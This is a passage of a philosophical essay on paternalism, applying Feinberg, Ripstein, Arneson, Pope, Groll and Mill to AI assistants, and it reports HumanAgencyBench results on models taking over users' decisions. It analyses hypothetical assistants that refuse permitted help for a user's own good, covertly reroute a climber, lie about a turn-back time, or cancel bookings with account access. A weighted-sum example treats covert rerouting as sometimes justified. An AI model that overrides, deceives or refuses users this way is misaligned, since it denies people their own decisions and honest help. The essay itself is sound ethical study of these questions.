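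Some libertarians, by contrast, claim Kant's support for a property right in oneself that makes self-destructive conduct permissible. *Self-Ownership and the Categorical Imperative* (2025) presents them with a dilemma. If a person's body is part of her, then in destroying it she uses herself as a mere means, which Kant forbids as firmly as using other people that way. If her body is separate property, damaging it is not using a person as a means, so the libertarian cannot derive her ownership of it from Kant's rule against using people as mere means. The argument works against anyone who says that Kant saw nothing wrong in self-destruction. Ripstein can accept that Kant thought it wrong, because a person can have the right to decide something and still decide wrongly.

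Kant's theory of right includes one duty to oneself, which is not to make oneself a mere means for others. Ripstein regards the wrongfulness of slavery as an important starting point for the theory. Kant concluded that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because a contract needs two people who can owe each other something, and after this one only the master could. A slave who runs away therefore breaks no obligation. Kant's argument doesn't need Feinberg's practical reasons for not enforcing the contract or Mill's apparent appeal to the slave's own good.

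### The climb

The climber would be using her own legs, savings and free time, so the decision to climb is hers, whatever her reasons or her chance of dying. Kant might think her reckless, and an assistant that agrees may tell her so. An assistant that declines to help takes away none of her means, and Ripstein does not count refusing to work with someone as a wrong.

Lies are harder to classify on Kant's view than on Feinberg's. Kant wrote that telling someone an untruth does not in itself take anything that is hers, because she decides whether to believe it. An assistant that invents a reason for an early turn-back time might therefore seem to leave the climber's independence intact. A Kantian can answer that once the assistant has agreed to plan her climb, it owes her that plan, because Kant thought people could have a right to what someone else has agreed to do, as well as to objects.

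The clearest violations involve assistants with access to a user's accounts. Suppose the climber gives an assistant access to her email and bank account so it can book trains. If it cancels her mountain hut booking for her own safety, or searches her messages for signs of a heart condition, it uses her means for a purpose she did not set. Like the stranger in the bed, it wrongs her even if she never finds out and loses nothing.

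Feinberg and Ripstein may disagree about the rescue team. For Feinberg, serious danger to the rescuers might put the climb outside her domain. Ripstein would ask whether she uses their bodies or equipment without their agreement. If they are volunteers who decide for themselves whether to go out in a storm, she doesn't use them in that way, and the climb remains her decision. But if she takes a friend's ice axe without asking, she wrongs the friend even if she returns it clean and dry.

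They would also disagree about the instruction to hold her to a two o'clock turn-back time. Feinberg thought she could give up her right to change her mind, even if she was clear-headed on the ridge. On the Kantian view, a person's agreement binds her because someone else has a right to what she agreed to do. Here the assistant has agreed to hold her to the time, and only she has a right to that. If she is still thinking clearly at half past two, she can release the assistant from the agreement and ask it for the quickest way to the summit.

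## The view that sovereignty is one interest among others

Feinberg and Ripstein draw the boundary of a person's domain in different places, but neither lets the danger to her count against a decision inside it. Arneson, Pope and the American philosopher Sarah Conly think the danger should count, though they don't want others to run her life. Arneson doubts that paternalism is a desirable policy in general, and concludes only that it is sometimes acceptable and may even be required.

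### Harm to others and harm to oneself

Mill, Feinberg and their critics agree that preventing grave harm to others can justify limiting what a person does, even with her own body. *Sarah Conly's "The Limits of Liberty"* (2025), Conly's short account of her latest book, argues that a government may force people to be vaccinated against a contagious disease if the disease is dangerous enough and the vaccine is harmless. Suppose the disease threatened only the person who refused the vaccine. Her death would be as bad for her as a neighbour's death would be for the neighbour. Anyone who thinks the danger justifies force in the first case, but is no reason for it at all in the second, has to explain the difference.

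Consent makes the two cases different, because the neighbour did not agree to the risk and can complain about it, while the person who refused the vaccine chose hers and cannot. But consent may create only a strong presumption in favour of leaving her alone. Arneson points out that there can be good reasons against letting someone do what she has a right to do. A loss can be a reason to act even if no one has a complaint, which is why people rescue strangers from floods although the flood has wronged nobody.

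Arneson tests Feinberg's position on a law that makes people wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Feinberg gives non-paternalistic reasons for such laws: some walkers will not have thought about the danger, the public pays for their treatment, and a hunter who accidentally shoots someone is distressed by it. Arneson then imagines that every walker knows the danger, that they all have to buy insurance, and that accidents don't distress the hunters. He still finds the law sensible, and concludes that the danger to the walkers was enough to justify it all along. The example is persuasive partly because wearing a red jacket is such a small burden. A law that kept walkers out of the woods altogether would be much harder to defend on the same grounds.

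Conly goes further than Arneson needs to. In the Jacobin interview *How Much Liberty Should We Limit?* (2026), she argued that liberties, like toothpaste, are valuable only for what they produce. The liberty to vote produces a great deal of good, but when liberties do more harm than good, she says, "Losing those liberties is no loss." She would ban cigarettes and restrict restaurant portions. Ripstein's dentist is a difficult case for her view, because if the secret fluoride improves the campaigner's teeth and the campaigner never finds out, it is hard to see what Conly could say the campaigner has lost.

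Conly's case is stronger when people defeat their own purposes. *Against autonomy*, her 2014 article, begins with people who want long and healthy lives but eat food that gives them diabetes and heart disease. Stopping them might help them live as they want to. The climber may also want a long life, but she wants to climb the mountain too, and may have decided that the climb is worth some risk. If so, an assistant that stopped her would be correcting her priorities rather than a mistake about how to achieve her aims.

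Arneson also appeals to fairness. People differ, through no fault of their own, in how well they choose. Paternalistic rules may greatly benefit those who choose badly, who tend to have worse lives already, and do little or nothing for those who choose well. He suspects that antipaternalism is "an ideology of the good choosers". His argument matters to a company writing one rule for millions of users, some of whom will be reckless. But it depends on the rule stopping mostly bad choices, and an assistant that refuses to help with any dangerous climb will also stop many careful climbers.

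### Pope's conditions

If safety can outweigh sovereignty, we need a way to tell when it does. Pope offers seven conditions that he thinks are each necessary and together sufficient to justify hard paternalism. The restriction must protect the person from significant harm, be very likely to work, and prevent more harm than it causes. It must restrict her as little as possible, and there must be no morally better alternative available that restricts her less. Her interest in the activity must be weak or, if it is strong, irrational. Finally, there must be strong evidence that the other six conditions are met.

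The standard example is wearing a seat belt, a small nuisance that few people care about and that prevents deaths and crippling injuries. Pope cites the English philosopher Jonathan Glover, who supported laws requiring seat belts but opposed a ban on mountaineering. Glover wanted policy to balance reducing risk against frustrating people "in things that really matter to them". By this standard, the solo climber would probably be allowed to climb, since climbing may matter to her a great deal and is not obviously irrational. But Pope thinks his conditions would justify a ban on cigarettes.

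Pope applies the same conditions to doctors, spouses and governments, though he reports that many philosophers find paternalism harder to justify when it comes from the state. A wife can adapt what she does to a husband she knows well, while a law has to treat strangers alike. An assistant can tailor its answer to one person, but it knows hardly more about her than a legislator does unless she has told it a lot about herself. Even if one accepts hard paternalism in principle, the requirement of strong evidence would therefore rule out most of the interventions an assistant might consider.

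Pope (2005) argues in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?* that Feinberg weighs sovereignty against other interests without admitting it. Feinberg can approve of sensible health laws, Pope says, only because he "stretches" soft paternalism to cover restrictions on choices that are voluntary enough. Pope wants anyone who restricts liberty for a person's own good to say so, because then others can argue with the real reason. An assistant could make the same mistake by telling the climber that she has not thought the trip through, when she has and the assistant's real objection is that the mountain is too dangerous.

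### Small intrusions

Interests come in degrees, and so do intrusions on them. Arneson observes that a right against theft covers a spare shirt button as well as a house, and that a right not to be shot protects even a man falling from a tall building who will hit the ground in two seconds. The right against paternalism likewise rules out both a law requiring seat belts and a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice a person makes. Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right when the intrusion is slight and the good at stake is enormous. He adds that the good is always the person's own, so nobody is sacrificing her for others.

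Libertarians who say that people own themselves face a related problem. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines a pollutant from cars, planes and toasters whose only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. If each person owns her skin, and the size of an infringement makes no difference to how wrong it is, then causing an itch needs as strong a justification as taking someone's spare kidney. Driving and most industry would therefore be wrong. Tiny risks raise the same problem, since every plane imposes a small risk on the people below.

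The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick saw the problem and suggested that people may cross one another's boundaries without permission if they pay enough compensation. The person affected must end up no worse off by her own assessment, so an intruder's belief that the intrusion is good for her is not enough. Sobel argues that Nozick has still abandoned the strict boundary, because anyone who can pay may now cross it. He thinks it is more plausible to let the size of an infringement matter, but a defender of self-ownership who accepts this also loses the simple argument against taxation or paternalism, which did not require measuring infringements.

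Sobel notes that any theory of uniformly powerful, property-like rights will face these puzzles, however its defenders arrive at it. Ripstein's theory therefore faces them unless he can show that a little exhaust on someone's skin neither damages her means nor uses them. The puzzles are less of a problem for Feinberg, who allows one sovereign's claims to be weighed against another's. His ban on paternalism also doesn't cover a motorist who makes a pedestrian itch, since the motorist isn't acting for the pedestrian's good. An assistant can quite easily avoid overriding its users for their own good, whereas nobody can live without imposing small risks on other people. But Arneson's complaint that it is odd to treat every infringement as equally forbidden still applies to Feinberg.

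### Limits on what sovereignty covers

Others keep a strong right but limit what it protects. The philosopher Steven Wall argues in *Sovereignty and Consent* that the sovereignty principle and the harm principle complement each other and that neither has priority. He also finds limits to sovereignty when he examines the maxim that nobody is wronged by what they consent to. Arneson (2025), in a review of Wall's book *Enforcing Morality*, explains one such limit. Wall thinks a person has no right to consent to treatment that fails to respect her as a rational agent, and his possible examples include gladiators who agree to fight to the death. On this view, the decision to fight falls outside the gladiator's sovereignty, so his sovereignty is not being outweighed. Arneson suspects that if such fights are wrong, their effects on people's welfare explain why. Either way, this limit would not affect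 the climber, because she can take a risk for something she values and still respect herself as a rational agent.

The philosopher David Enoch distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Autonomy as sovereignty is having the final say over a matter, and autonomy as non-alienation is living in line with one's own deep commitments. A law requiring helmets takes away a motorcyclist's final say over whether to wear one, but her life still reflects what she cares about unless riding without a helmet is part of who she is. If someone stops the climber after she has prepared for years, she may lose both kinds of autonomy. The distinction helps explain why some intrusions seem minor and others serious.

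An assistant might also use the distinction to justify overriding the user. Suppose the climber has often told the assistant that her family comes first. It might cancel her trip, believing that this protects her from alienation from her deeper commitments, and so take away her final say. But she may have already considered her family and decided to go. An assistant that values both kinds of autonomy should remind her of what she said and let her decide.

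### Two ways to keep her out of a gully

An example with invented numbers shows how weighing works. Suppose the climb has one serious danger, a gully that kills one climber in a hundred. The climber has read the warning and still wants to go that way. The assistant is guiding her by phone and can change her bookings. It could wait until she is in cloud and steer her onto the ridge beside the gully without her ever noticing, which would add twenty minutes. Or it could cancel her hut and train, forcing her to stay at home. Either intervention would remove the same one-in-a-hundred risk of death.

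Suppose a user plans a trip that carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of death. If her death counts as a loss of 10,000 points, the risk counts as a loss of 100. Changing her route would set back her interest in deciding for herself by 2 points, and cancelling the trip would set it back by 60. The assistant multiplies each setback by a weight that reflects how much sovereignty matters compared with safety. On this view, it should make either change only if the weighted setback is less than 100.

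| Weight given to sovereignty | Changing the route | Cancelling the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 against 100: intervene | 60 against 100: intervene |
| 10 | 20 against 100: intervene | 600 against 100: leave her alone |
| 100 | 200 against 100: leave her alone | 6,000 against 100: leave her alone |
| Absolute | Leave her alone | Leave her alone |

With a weight of 10, the slight intrusion (changing the route) is acceptable and the grave one (cancelling the climb) is not, as Arneson and Pope expect. Changing the route becomes unacceptable if the weight is above 50, and cancelling becomes acceptable if it is below about 1.7. The sum leaves out what the climb is worth to her, which would count further against cancelling. Conly gives the final say no value of its own, so for her the weight is zero and the verdict depends on what the sum leaves out.

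A very large weight is still different from an absolute bar. If the gully killed half the people who entered it, the loss would be 5,000, and someone who gave sovereignty a weight of 100 would change her route but not cancel the trip. If it killed everyone, the loss would be 10,000, and cancelling would be justified too at that weight. Feinberg would leave her alone in both cases, though he would want much better evidence that she understood what she was choosing.

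The figure of 2 points is easy to challenge because it covers the twenty minutes and the small change of plan but gives almost no weight to her own guide misleading her. If counting that raises the setback to 20 points, multiplying by a weight of 10 gives 200, and the assistant should leave her on her chosen route. Pope concedes that conditions like his stay somewhat indeterminate and need adjusting as new cases come up. This is a bigger problem for a climber in cloud than for a philosopher, because the climber cannot know which figure her guide has chosen.

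### Whether authority can yield

Feinberg would reject the whole calculation. Pope quotes him calling sovereignty "an all or nothing concept" and likening a trivial interference with it to a minor invasion of virginity. There is a good argument for this view. If the climber's decision stands only when the stakes are low enough, whoever judges the stakes has the last word, and her decision becomes a recommendation that others usually accept. She would have authority over choices that nobody much minded and lose it in serious disagreements, when she would most need it.

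Those who weigh sovereignty against other interests can answer that authority is often real without being absolute. A landowner can keep out her neighbours and even the mayor, although the government may force her to sell a field for a railway. In the gully example, a weight of 10 prevents the assistant from cancelling the trip even though, on the figures given, cancelling would benefit the user's safety more than it would harm her interest in deciding. Arneson calls a right weak if other reasons can ever defeat it, but such a right may still defeat most other reasons.

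Feinberg later softened his position. Pope traces the change to *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), the last volume of Feinberg's work on criminal law, where Feinberg retreats from what he calls "bold liberalism" to "cautious liberalism". He grants that a person's own good is always relevant to whether the law may restrict her, but says it is rarely, if ever, weighty enough to prevail. Pope's reading of this as a conversion to balancing seems too strong, since Feinberg called the concession trivial, compared the weights on the two sides to a finite number and an infinite one, and named no case in which the person's own good would prevail.

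Before the government takes the landowner's field, she can usually contest the decision in front of someone with no stake in the railway. The climber lacks this protection, because the assistant that weighs her sovereignty against her safety also estimates the danger, chooses the weight and acts on the result. If it steers her onto the ridge without telling her, she will not know it has overruled her and so cannot appeal.

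## Whether refusing to help violates a person's sovereignty

Feinberg and Kant wrote mainly about force. An assistant that declines to plan the climb uses no force against the climber and does nothing without her knowledge, so it is not obvious that their theories give her grounds for complaint.

### What a refusal takes from her

On Ripstein's account, refusing to help a person takes nothing from her, because her independence gives her no claim to anyone else's means. Groll (2012) makes a similar point in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*. A hundred dollars from your wallet might do me good, but my wanting it gives me no right to it.

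An assistant is a means that belongs to the company that runs it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow the company's published guidance and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Newsroom America reports that under the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec, users direct the model's work within limits that others have set. The climber is therefore like someone hiring a guide through an agency. She picks the mountain, but she can't make the agency accept every booking. If a company has sold her a planning service that covers winter climbs, she can complain when the assistant declines to plan one. But her complaint is about a broken agreement, and the company could avoid it by promising less.

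Feinberg's comparison with states is less clear. A country that refuses to lend Peru money has not invaded it. But if the country offers the loan only on the condition that Peru adopt a budget the lender wrote, many Peruvians would say that foreigners were trying to govern them, even though no foreign official had crossed the border. An assistant that agrees to plan a woman's climb only if she takes a partner puts her in a similar position, although Feinberg's objection to force doesn't cover that condition.

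*Internal and External Paternalism* counts an omission as paternalistic only if it limits a person's liberty or interferes with her decision-making. This includes interference with her freedom of information, which matters here because assistants mostly provide information. An assistant that won't discuss avalanche conditions hasn't stopped her from reading the forecast elsewhere, but it comes much closer to interfering if it lets her think there is nothing more to know.

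### Whose judgement settles the matter

In 2000 the American philosopher Seana Shiffrin offered an account of paternalism that covers refusals to help. She was defending courts that decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts, which critics call paternalistic. Such a court forbids nothing, like the court that will not enforce Feinberg's slavery contract. For Shiffrin, a refusal is paternalistic if the helper withholds help because she puts her own judgement in place of the other person's, on a matter within that person's control. On this account, a court is not being paternalistic if it refuses only because it will not assist exploitation.

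Paternalism does not require a kind motive. Shiffrin, in a passage quoted by Groll, says it can be enough that the paternalist "knows better than the agent" about something the agent has authority to do herself. An assistant that refuses to write the wedding speech a user wants because it considers her jokes weak is paternalistic in this sense, even though nobody's welfare is at stake.

*Identity Threat* applies Shiffrin's idea to a case in which Tina thinks she can judge better than Ursula where Ursula should study, and steers Ursula's choice accordingly. Ursula may admit that Tina knows more about education, but she is unlikely to accept that this entitles Tina to guide her choices. Likewise, an assistant may know more about avalanches than the climber does without gaining any authority over whether she climbs in winter.

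Groll's main example is Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands the operation and refuses it. Suppose his doctor tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he asked for, yet he can fairly object that it was not her decision. She treated his wish as one part of what was good for him, and this time it outweighed the rest. Groll calls that treating his will as "substantially decisive". She should have treated it as "structurally decisive", which means that once Bob has decided, his own good is no longer one of her reasons.

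The same distinction applies to the assistant that weighed the climber's sovereignty against the danger of the gully. With a weight of 10, it left her bookings alone, as she wanted, but it was not deferring to her, because it did so only when the sum favored it.

Groll then considers what Bob could demand if he wanted an operation. Bob has no right to surgery, since a doctor may have reasons for declining that are unrelated to him. On one account that Groll examines, Bob can still demand that the doctor not refuse simply for his own good, which is a weaker claim than a right to be helped but a stronger one than a right to be left alone.

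### The same refusal for different reasons

Suppose two mountain guides refuse to arrange the climber's solo trip. One stopped arranging solo trips after a client died and can't in good conscience arrange another. The other refuses because he thinks climbing alone would be bad for her. She loses the same help either way, but on Shiffrin's and Groll's accounts only the second guide fails to respect her.

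The reason for a refusal matters even when the result is the same, because it often affects what the helper does next. The guide with the troubled conscience can pass on a colleague's number, since he only objects to taking part in the climb himself, while the other guide has a motive to withhold it.

In Groll's own example, the act stays the same but the reason for it varies. Eleanor owns a large company and bans trans fats from its cafeteria, although all her employees oppose the ban. Groll thinks she does nothing wrong if her aim is to cut the company's health-care costs, but that she does something wrong if she acts only for the employees' good. He is less sure about an Eleanor who doesn't want her company to contribute to unhealthy eating, but he agrees with Shiffrin that conscientious objection is different from paternalism. The guide's case can be just as unclear, because his conscience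 may be troubled by the thought of her dying.

An act can also have more than one motive. Groll is inclined to call such an act paternalistic if concern for the other person's good would have been enough on its own to motivate it, and less inclined if that concern was necessary but not sufficient.

By Groll's standard, a company may refuse to plan solo climbs because it fears lawsuits, and OpenAI lists maintaining its "license to operate" among its goals. A company could therefore redescribe almost any refusal meant for the user's own good as protecting itself. A distinction that Van Oosterum draws may help. When Groll and others hold that some reasons should be excluded, this can mean that nobody should act from those reasons or that those reasons cannot justify what someone does. The second version suits assistants better, because nobody has to establish what a model's motives are. A reviewer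 can set aside the user's own good and ask whether the remaining reasons justify the refusal. For example, poor snow data might justify leaving out a route, but a general wish to keep the climber safe would not.

Groll doubts that a right to decide explains every case. He imagines another owner, Zella, whose employees ask for a ban on trans fats. She agrees that the ban would be good for them and introduces it, but she doesn't think their wishes settle the matter. If people have authority over their own good, Zella wrongs her employees as Eleanor does, but Groll thinks she does nothing wrong. He therefore suggests that paternalism towards a competent person is wrong because of the belief that she will probably fail to use good judgement. An assistant that refuses to help the climber because it expects her to choose badly is at fault on either explanation.

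Groll admits that he has not explained why acting on such a belief is wrong when the belief is true. People who weigh sovereignty against other interests would say that it is sometimes permissible. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul 2022) attributes to Groll the view that hard paternalism always violates a competent adult's right and is to that extent wrong. Pope could accept this and still think that a grave enough danger justifies a refusal. But he also requires that an intervention be very likely to work, and refusing to help plan a climb rarely stops a determined climber.

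### Users with no other source of help

A refusal is more serious when the user can't get the help elsewhere. *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll 2018) describes Fatima, who loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warning that she may lose her hearing within a year if she doesn't wear earplugs. Suppose tickets for tonight's concert are available only through one company's assistant, which refuses to sell her one because of the risk to her hearing. She misses the concert, just as she would if someone had locked her in her flat. Shiffrin and Groll can explain what is wrong with the refusal.

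Suppose the assistant refuses because the company's owner detests the band. This isn't paternalism, since nobody has questioned Fatima's judgement about her own life, but she still doesn't get the help. If she also has a complaint in this case, it must be that she depends on the company.

Ripstein could say that Fatima still has all her own means and only lacks a ticket. In his example, though, a slave with a kind master is unfree because of the master's discretion. Missing one concert is not comparable, but if a woman needed the same assistant to bank, travel and consult a doctor, the company would have discretion over most of the purposes she could adopt. A Kantian might then favour public rules requiring the company to serve everyone on equal terms, as the law often requires of water suppliers.

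A duty to help would depend on how much the user needs the assistant. A climber who can buy a guidebook has only a weak claim to help. Someone whose phone is her only source of medical information has a much stronger one, and telling her to ask elsewhere doesn't help her. The number of users also matters. People turned away by one climbing guide can try another, but if all the large AI companies adopt the same rule, the effect is close to a legal ban, even though no legislature has passed one.

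### Making the decision for her

An assistant can also do too much by taking over a decision that belongs to the user. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models make major life decisions for people who beg them to. This test, "Defer Important Decisions", covers one of the benchmark's six behaviours. A high score means that the model left the decision with the user.

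The researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write 3,000 candidate requests for the test and grade them for quality. They kept the best 2,000 and chose a varied 500 from those. In early trials the models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's exhaustion or distrust of her own judgement. One simulated user has early breast cancer and four days to choose between two operations. The survival rates she gives are almost equal, but the cancer is more likely to return after the less extensive operation, and she fears what the other would do to her self-image and her marriage. She asks the model to choose and says she will pass its answer to her surgeons. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored each reply by starting at ten points and deducting points for each fault on a list.

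The 25 models in the main test, all released by August 2025, averaged 39.2%. A model typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

| Developer | Models tested | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 59.5% | 32.8% | 74.2% |
| Google | 4 | 42.5% | 17.3% | 80.5% |
| Meta | 3 | 30.3% | 17.5% | 46.6% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 26.1% | 2.1% | 48.8% |
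| xAI | 2 | 17.8% | 14.2% | 21.4% |

On this behaviour, o3's scores agreed closely with a Google model's scores for the same replies. This agreement suggests that the models can apply the list of faults consistently, but it doesn't suggest that recommending an option is a fault.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested nine models from 2026 under different standing instructions. On this behaviour, the models scored an average of 30.1 points higher when told to support the user's autonomy than when told to answer directly and without needless caveats. The other five behaviours changed less. The gap was 51.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of the gap comes from the models following instructions, because the autonomy instruction told them not to take control of important decisions. The researchers published these gaps without the underlying scores, so it is unclear whether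 the newer models leave more decisions to users by default.

A low score does not always mean that a model has violated anyone's sovereignty. The cancer patient asked for a recommendation, and Mill thought people may freely give advice. Feinberg would add that her authority includes the power to let someone else choose. If an assistant withholds its opinion because it thinks she would be better off deciding for herself, it refuses her request for her own good, which is what Groll objects to.

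Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people should not rely on current models for consequential decisions after one brief exchange. Groll could accept this reason because it concerns the helper's ability, though it weakens as models improve and conversations lengthen. The researchers also appeal to "sourcehood", the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of her own actions. That is a good reason to show her how the options differ, but it does little to justify refusing to answer her.

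An assistant could tell the patient that, given her figures, the choice depends mostly on how she weighs the risk of recurrence against the effects of the larger operation. It could then say which way it leans and why. It would be taking over her decision if it presented its preference as the only sensible medical answer or booked the operation before she replied.

### Predicting what she would decide

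An assistant may also take over a decision by acting on a forecast of what the user will want later. In a passage of the October 2026 Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse", which is very close to Shiffrin's description of paternalism. OpenAI also warns there that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail users in situations they did not foresee.

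OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to new information or a chance to think more slowly, and to raise this with the user when appropriate. Suppose an assistant expects that a solo climber would take a partner if she read the accident reports for her route. It can show her the reports and explain why they seem relevant. It should not book a partner for her, because she has not decided to take one.

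Groll's argument helps explain why forecasting a person's decision is no substitute for letting her make it. If the climber has not yet formed a will on a question, an assistant cannot treat her will as settling it. Groll imagines Sabina, who pays off her friend Ernest's debts without considering whether he wants her to, though he does. He thinks she still shows a paternalistic attitude, because Ernest's wishes had no influence on what she did. An assistant that forecasts the climber's wishes does consider them, but it still acts before she has made up her mind. Better forecasts would not remove this problem, just as a pollster who could predict every vote would have no right to fill in the ballots.

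An assistant that declines to plan the climb because it predicts she will regret it also substitutes its forecast for her decision. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants a model to check with the user when it expects that she might not endorse her request on reflection. The check leaves the decision with her only if the assistant acts on her answer, even if she answers at once without reading the accident reports.

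## Which decisions count as self-regarding

An assistant can defer to users on their own affairs only if it can tell which affairs are their own. Mill's critics have long objected that hardly any are, because almost everything people do affects somebody else. *The Traditional Interpretation*, a chapter by the philosopher C. L. Ten on The Victorian Web, gives Robert Paul Wolff's version of the objection, in which having a Catholic in the neighbourhood may pain a devout Calvinist as much as a blow to the face would. If that kind of pain counts, Mill's principle protects only acts so trivial that nobody would want to stop them.

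Mill anticipated the objection and granted much of it, so he excluded from the self-regarding category only decisions that break a definite duty to someone, or that cause or risk definite damage to others. He thought the law should not punish a man just for being drunk, but should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty. A father whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his children wrongs them, but he would have wronged them just as much if he had put the money into a prudent investment. Mill thought society could bear vaguer injuries for the sake of freedom.

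Mill's disciple John Morley added that remote effects on others should not count, and neither should the loss of useful things the person might have done instead. C. L. Ten replies that this does not exclude the disgust of Wolff's Calvinist, because that disgust is immediate.

### Rees on interests

In 1960 the political theorist J. C. Rees argued in "A Re-Reading of Mill on Liberty" that the critics had misread Mill. Rees said that in the most important passages, Mill was concerned with acts that affect other people's interests, a narrower class than acts that affect other people. Whether a man's tattoo upsets his mother is a question of fact that depends partly on how easily she gets upset. Deciding whether it damages her interests also requires standards about what is important, and by most people's standards an adult son's tattoo doesn't damage his mother's interests.

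Rees tied these interests to the prevailing standards of what people can legitimately expect from one another. Richard Wollheim objected that this makes Mill's principle conservative and relativistic. People would gain freedom only after the majority had changed its mind, and they would have more of it in some countries than in others. Mill feared such majorities, and gave the example of a mostly Muslim country that bans pork out of sincere revulsion. On Rees's reading, the majority could defend the ban by treating freedom from the sight of pork as a recognised interest.

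Ted Honderich, who had criticised both Rees and Wollheim in *Mill on liberty* (1967), proposed using the interests people ought to have, judged by what would produce the most happiness. Ten thinks this makes Mill's principle redundant, since anyone applying it would already have to calculate what was best overall.

Ten also doubts that Mill distinguished interests from effects, because Mill uses the two words interchangeably and says that society may have an indirect interest in self-regarding conduct. Ten thinks the distinction that matters to Mill is between direct and indirect effects. An effect is indirect if it reaches other people only because they dislike the act or think it wrong. But Ten credits Rees with showing that Mill never thought self-regarding acts had no effect on others.

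### Four tests

This debate and the theories of Feinberg and Ripstein supply four tests for whether a decision is the user's own.

- Any effect: the decision is hers only if it affects nobody else, apart from adults who have agreed to it.
- Setback to an interest: it is hers unless it damages an interest of someone who has not agreed. An interest here is something that accepted standards treat as important, not a mere taste or sensitivity.
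- Violation of a right: it is hers unless it uses or damages another person's body, abilities or property without permission, or breaks an agreement that gives someone a claim on her. This is the Kantian test, based on *Beyond the Harm Principle*. It leaves her some decisions that hurt others badly, as it left Sam free to open his shop.
- Directly and primarily: it is hers if the interests it affects directly, and in the first instance, are her own or belong to people who have consented. This is the test that Feinberg takes from Mill.

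The table applies the tests to five decisions. "Yes" means the decision is the user's own. The employee gives the notice her contract requires. The memoir is true and draws on the writer's own memories, but her relatives have not agreed to appear in it. The vaccine protects against a contagious disease.

| Decision | Any effect | Setback to an interest | Violation of a right | Directly and primarily |
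|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting a job | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Getting a tattoo | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Having a vasectomy that a wife opposes | No | Depends on local standards | Yes | Doubtful |
| Publishing a memoir about one's family | No | No | Yes, unless it uses their private papers | No |
| Refusing a vaccine | No | No | Yes, but not exposing others while infectious | No |

Under the test in the first column, no decision is self-regarding, since even a tattoo may upset someone's mother. Holtug (2002) similarly argues that the harm principle protects too little liberty if any negative effect can count as harm. Holtug also considers narrower definitions, some based on welfare and some on moral ideas, and concludes that none of them makes the principle plausible. An assistant doesn't need a complete theory of harm to judge the tattoo and the job, because the other three tests give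 matching results in each case. An employer can expect notice, but has no claim to keep an employee who wants to leave.

The vasectomy is a harder case. Feinberg leaves sterilisation to the patient only if no other interests are directly involved, and a wife who hoped to have children with her husband has an interest in the operation because it ends that hope. Under the Kantian test, though, the decision is the husband's because he is the one having the surgery, and most people would probably agree that a wife cannot forbid it.

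The Kantian test works less well for the memoir. The writer uses only her own words and memories, yet a true chapter about her brother's addiction could get him fired. Feinberg includes personal information in a person's domain, and this applies to the brother as well as the writer. An assistant would do best to start with Feinberg's test, which covers effects like this one, and to reserve the Kantian test for questions about who may decide what happens to someone's body.

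The vaccine row also depends on the disease. Tetanus does not spread from person to person, so refusing a tetanus vaccine is the user's own decision under every test except the first.

### Grief and offence

Mill was especially keen not to count offence as harm. He compared a bigot's annoyance at someone else's religion to a thief's desire for a purse, which nobody would weigh against the owner's desire to keep it. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out that he also contrasted conduct that harms people with conduct they merely consider foolish, perverse or wrong.

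The argument for counting offence is that it causes suffering. Ten imagines people who believe so strongly in keeping Sunday holy that Sunday entertainments make them physically ill. They would be well without the entertainments, even if one blames their unusual sensitivity. Wollheim argued that such distress should be ignored, since otherwise an act could become wrong simply because enough people feel strongly that it is. Ten answers that a utilitarian has to count all suffering, including suffering caused by moral beliefs, and concludes that Wollheim failed to reconcile Mill's view with utilitarianism. Feinberg and Ripstein avoid this difficulty because neither bases a person's authority on a sum of pleasures and pains.

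Grief differs from disapproval because it usually comes from losing something. A wife who will not have the children she wanted because her husband has a vasectomy loses far more than someone who finds vasectomies distasteful. Mill thought that a man whose habits pain his family may deserve reproach for unkindness, but not punishment. An assistant can therefore mention the wife's grief, which the husband may care about a great deal, and still help him find a surgeon.

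### Costs to public services

If a climber breaks her leg, taxpayers who never agreed to the climb may pay for the helicopter and the hospital. This cost to other people is the usual reason for saying that dangerous hobbies concern everyone.

But public hospitals also treat football injuries and the illnesses of careful people who live to ninety. If costs like these stopped a decision from being self-regarding, very few decisions about health would remain a person's own. Mill answered a similar argument from a temperance campaigner, who complained that the drink trade created misery he was "taxed to support". Mill replied that this amounted to claiming a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they ought. A government can recover the money by requiring climbers to buy insurance, and still let them decide whether to climb.

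Mill also disliked the pretence in such arguments. If society was going to punish adults for neglecting themselves, he would rather it did so openly for their own sake than claim to be protecting the benefits they might have provided to others. An assistant makes a similar pretence when it brings up the cost of rescue but is really worried about the climber's safety.

### Bad example

Mill argued that a person who ruins himself should do more good than harm by his example, because others see the consequences. This is true of a drunkard whose friends can see his decline, but not of a climber who survives by luck and posts a photograph from the summit, because people who see the photograph see his success and not the risk he took.

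A better reason for discounting the climber's example is that adults who copy her make their own decisions, so she is not responsible for their climbs. This reason is weaker when children are watching. It is also weaker when imitators endanger others, so a well-known person who campaigns against a measles vaccine cannot dismiss the results as other people's choices.

### Many small effects

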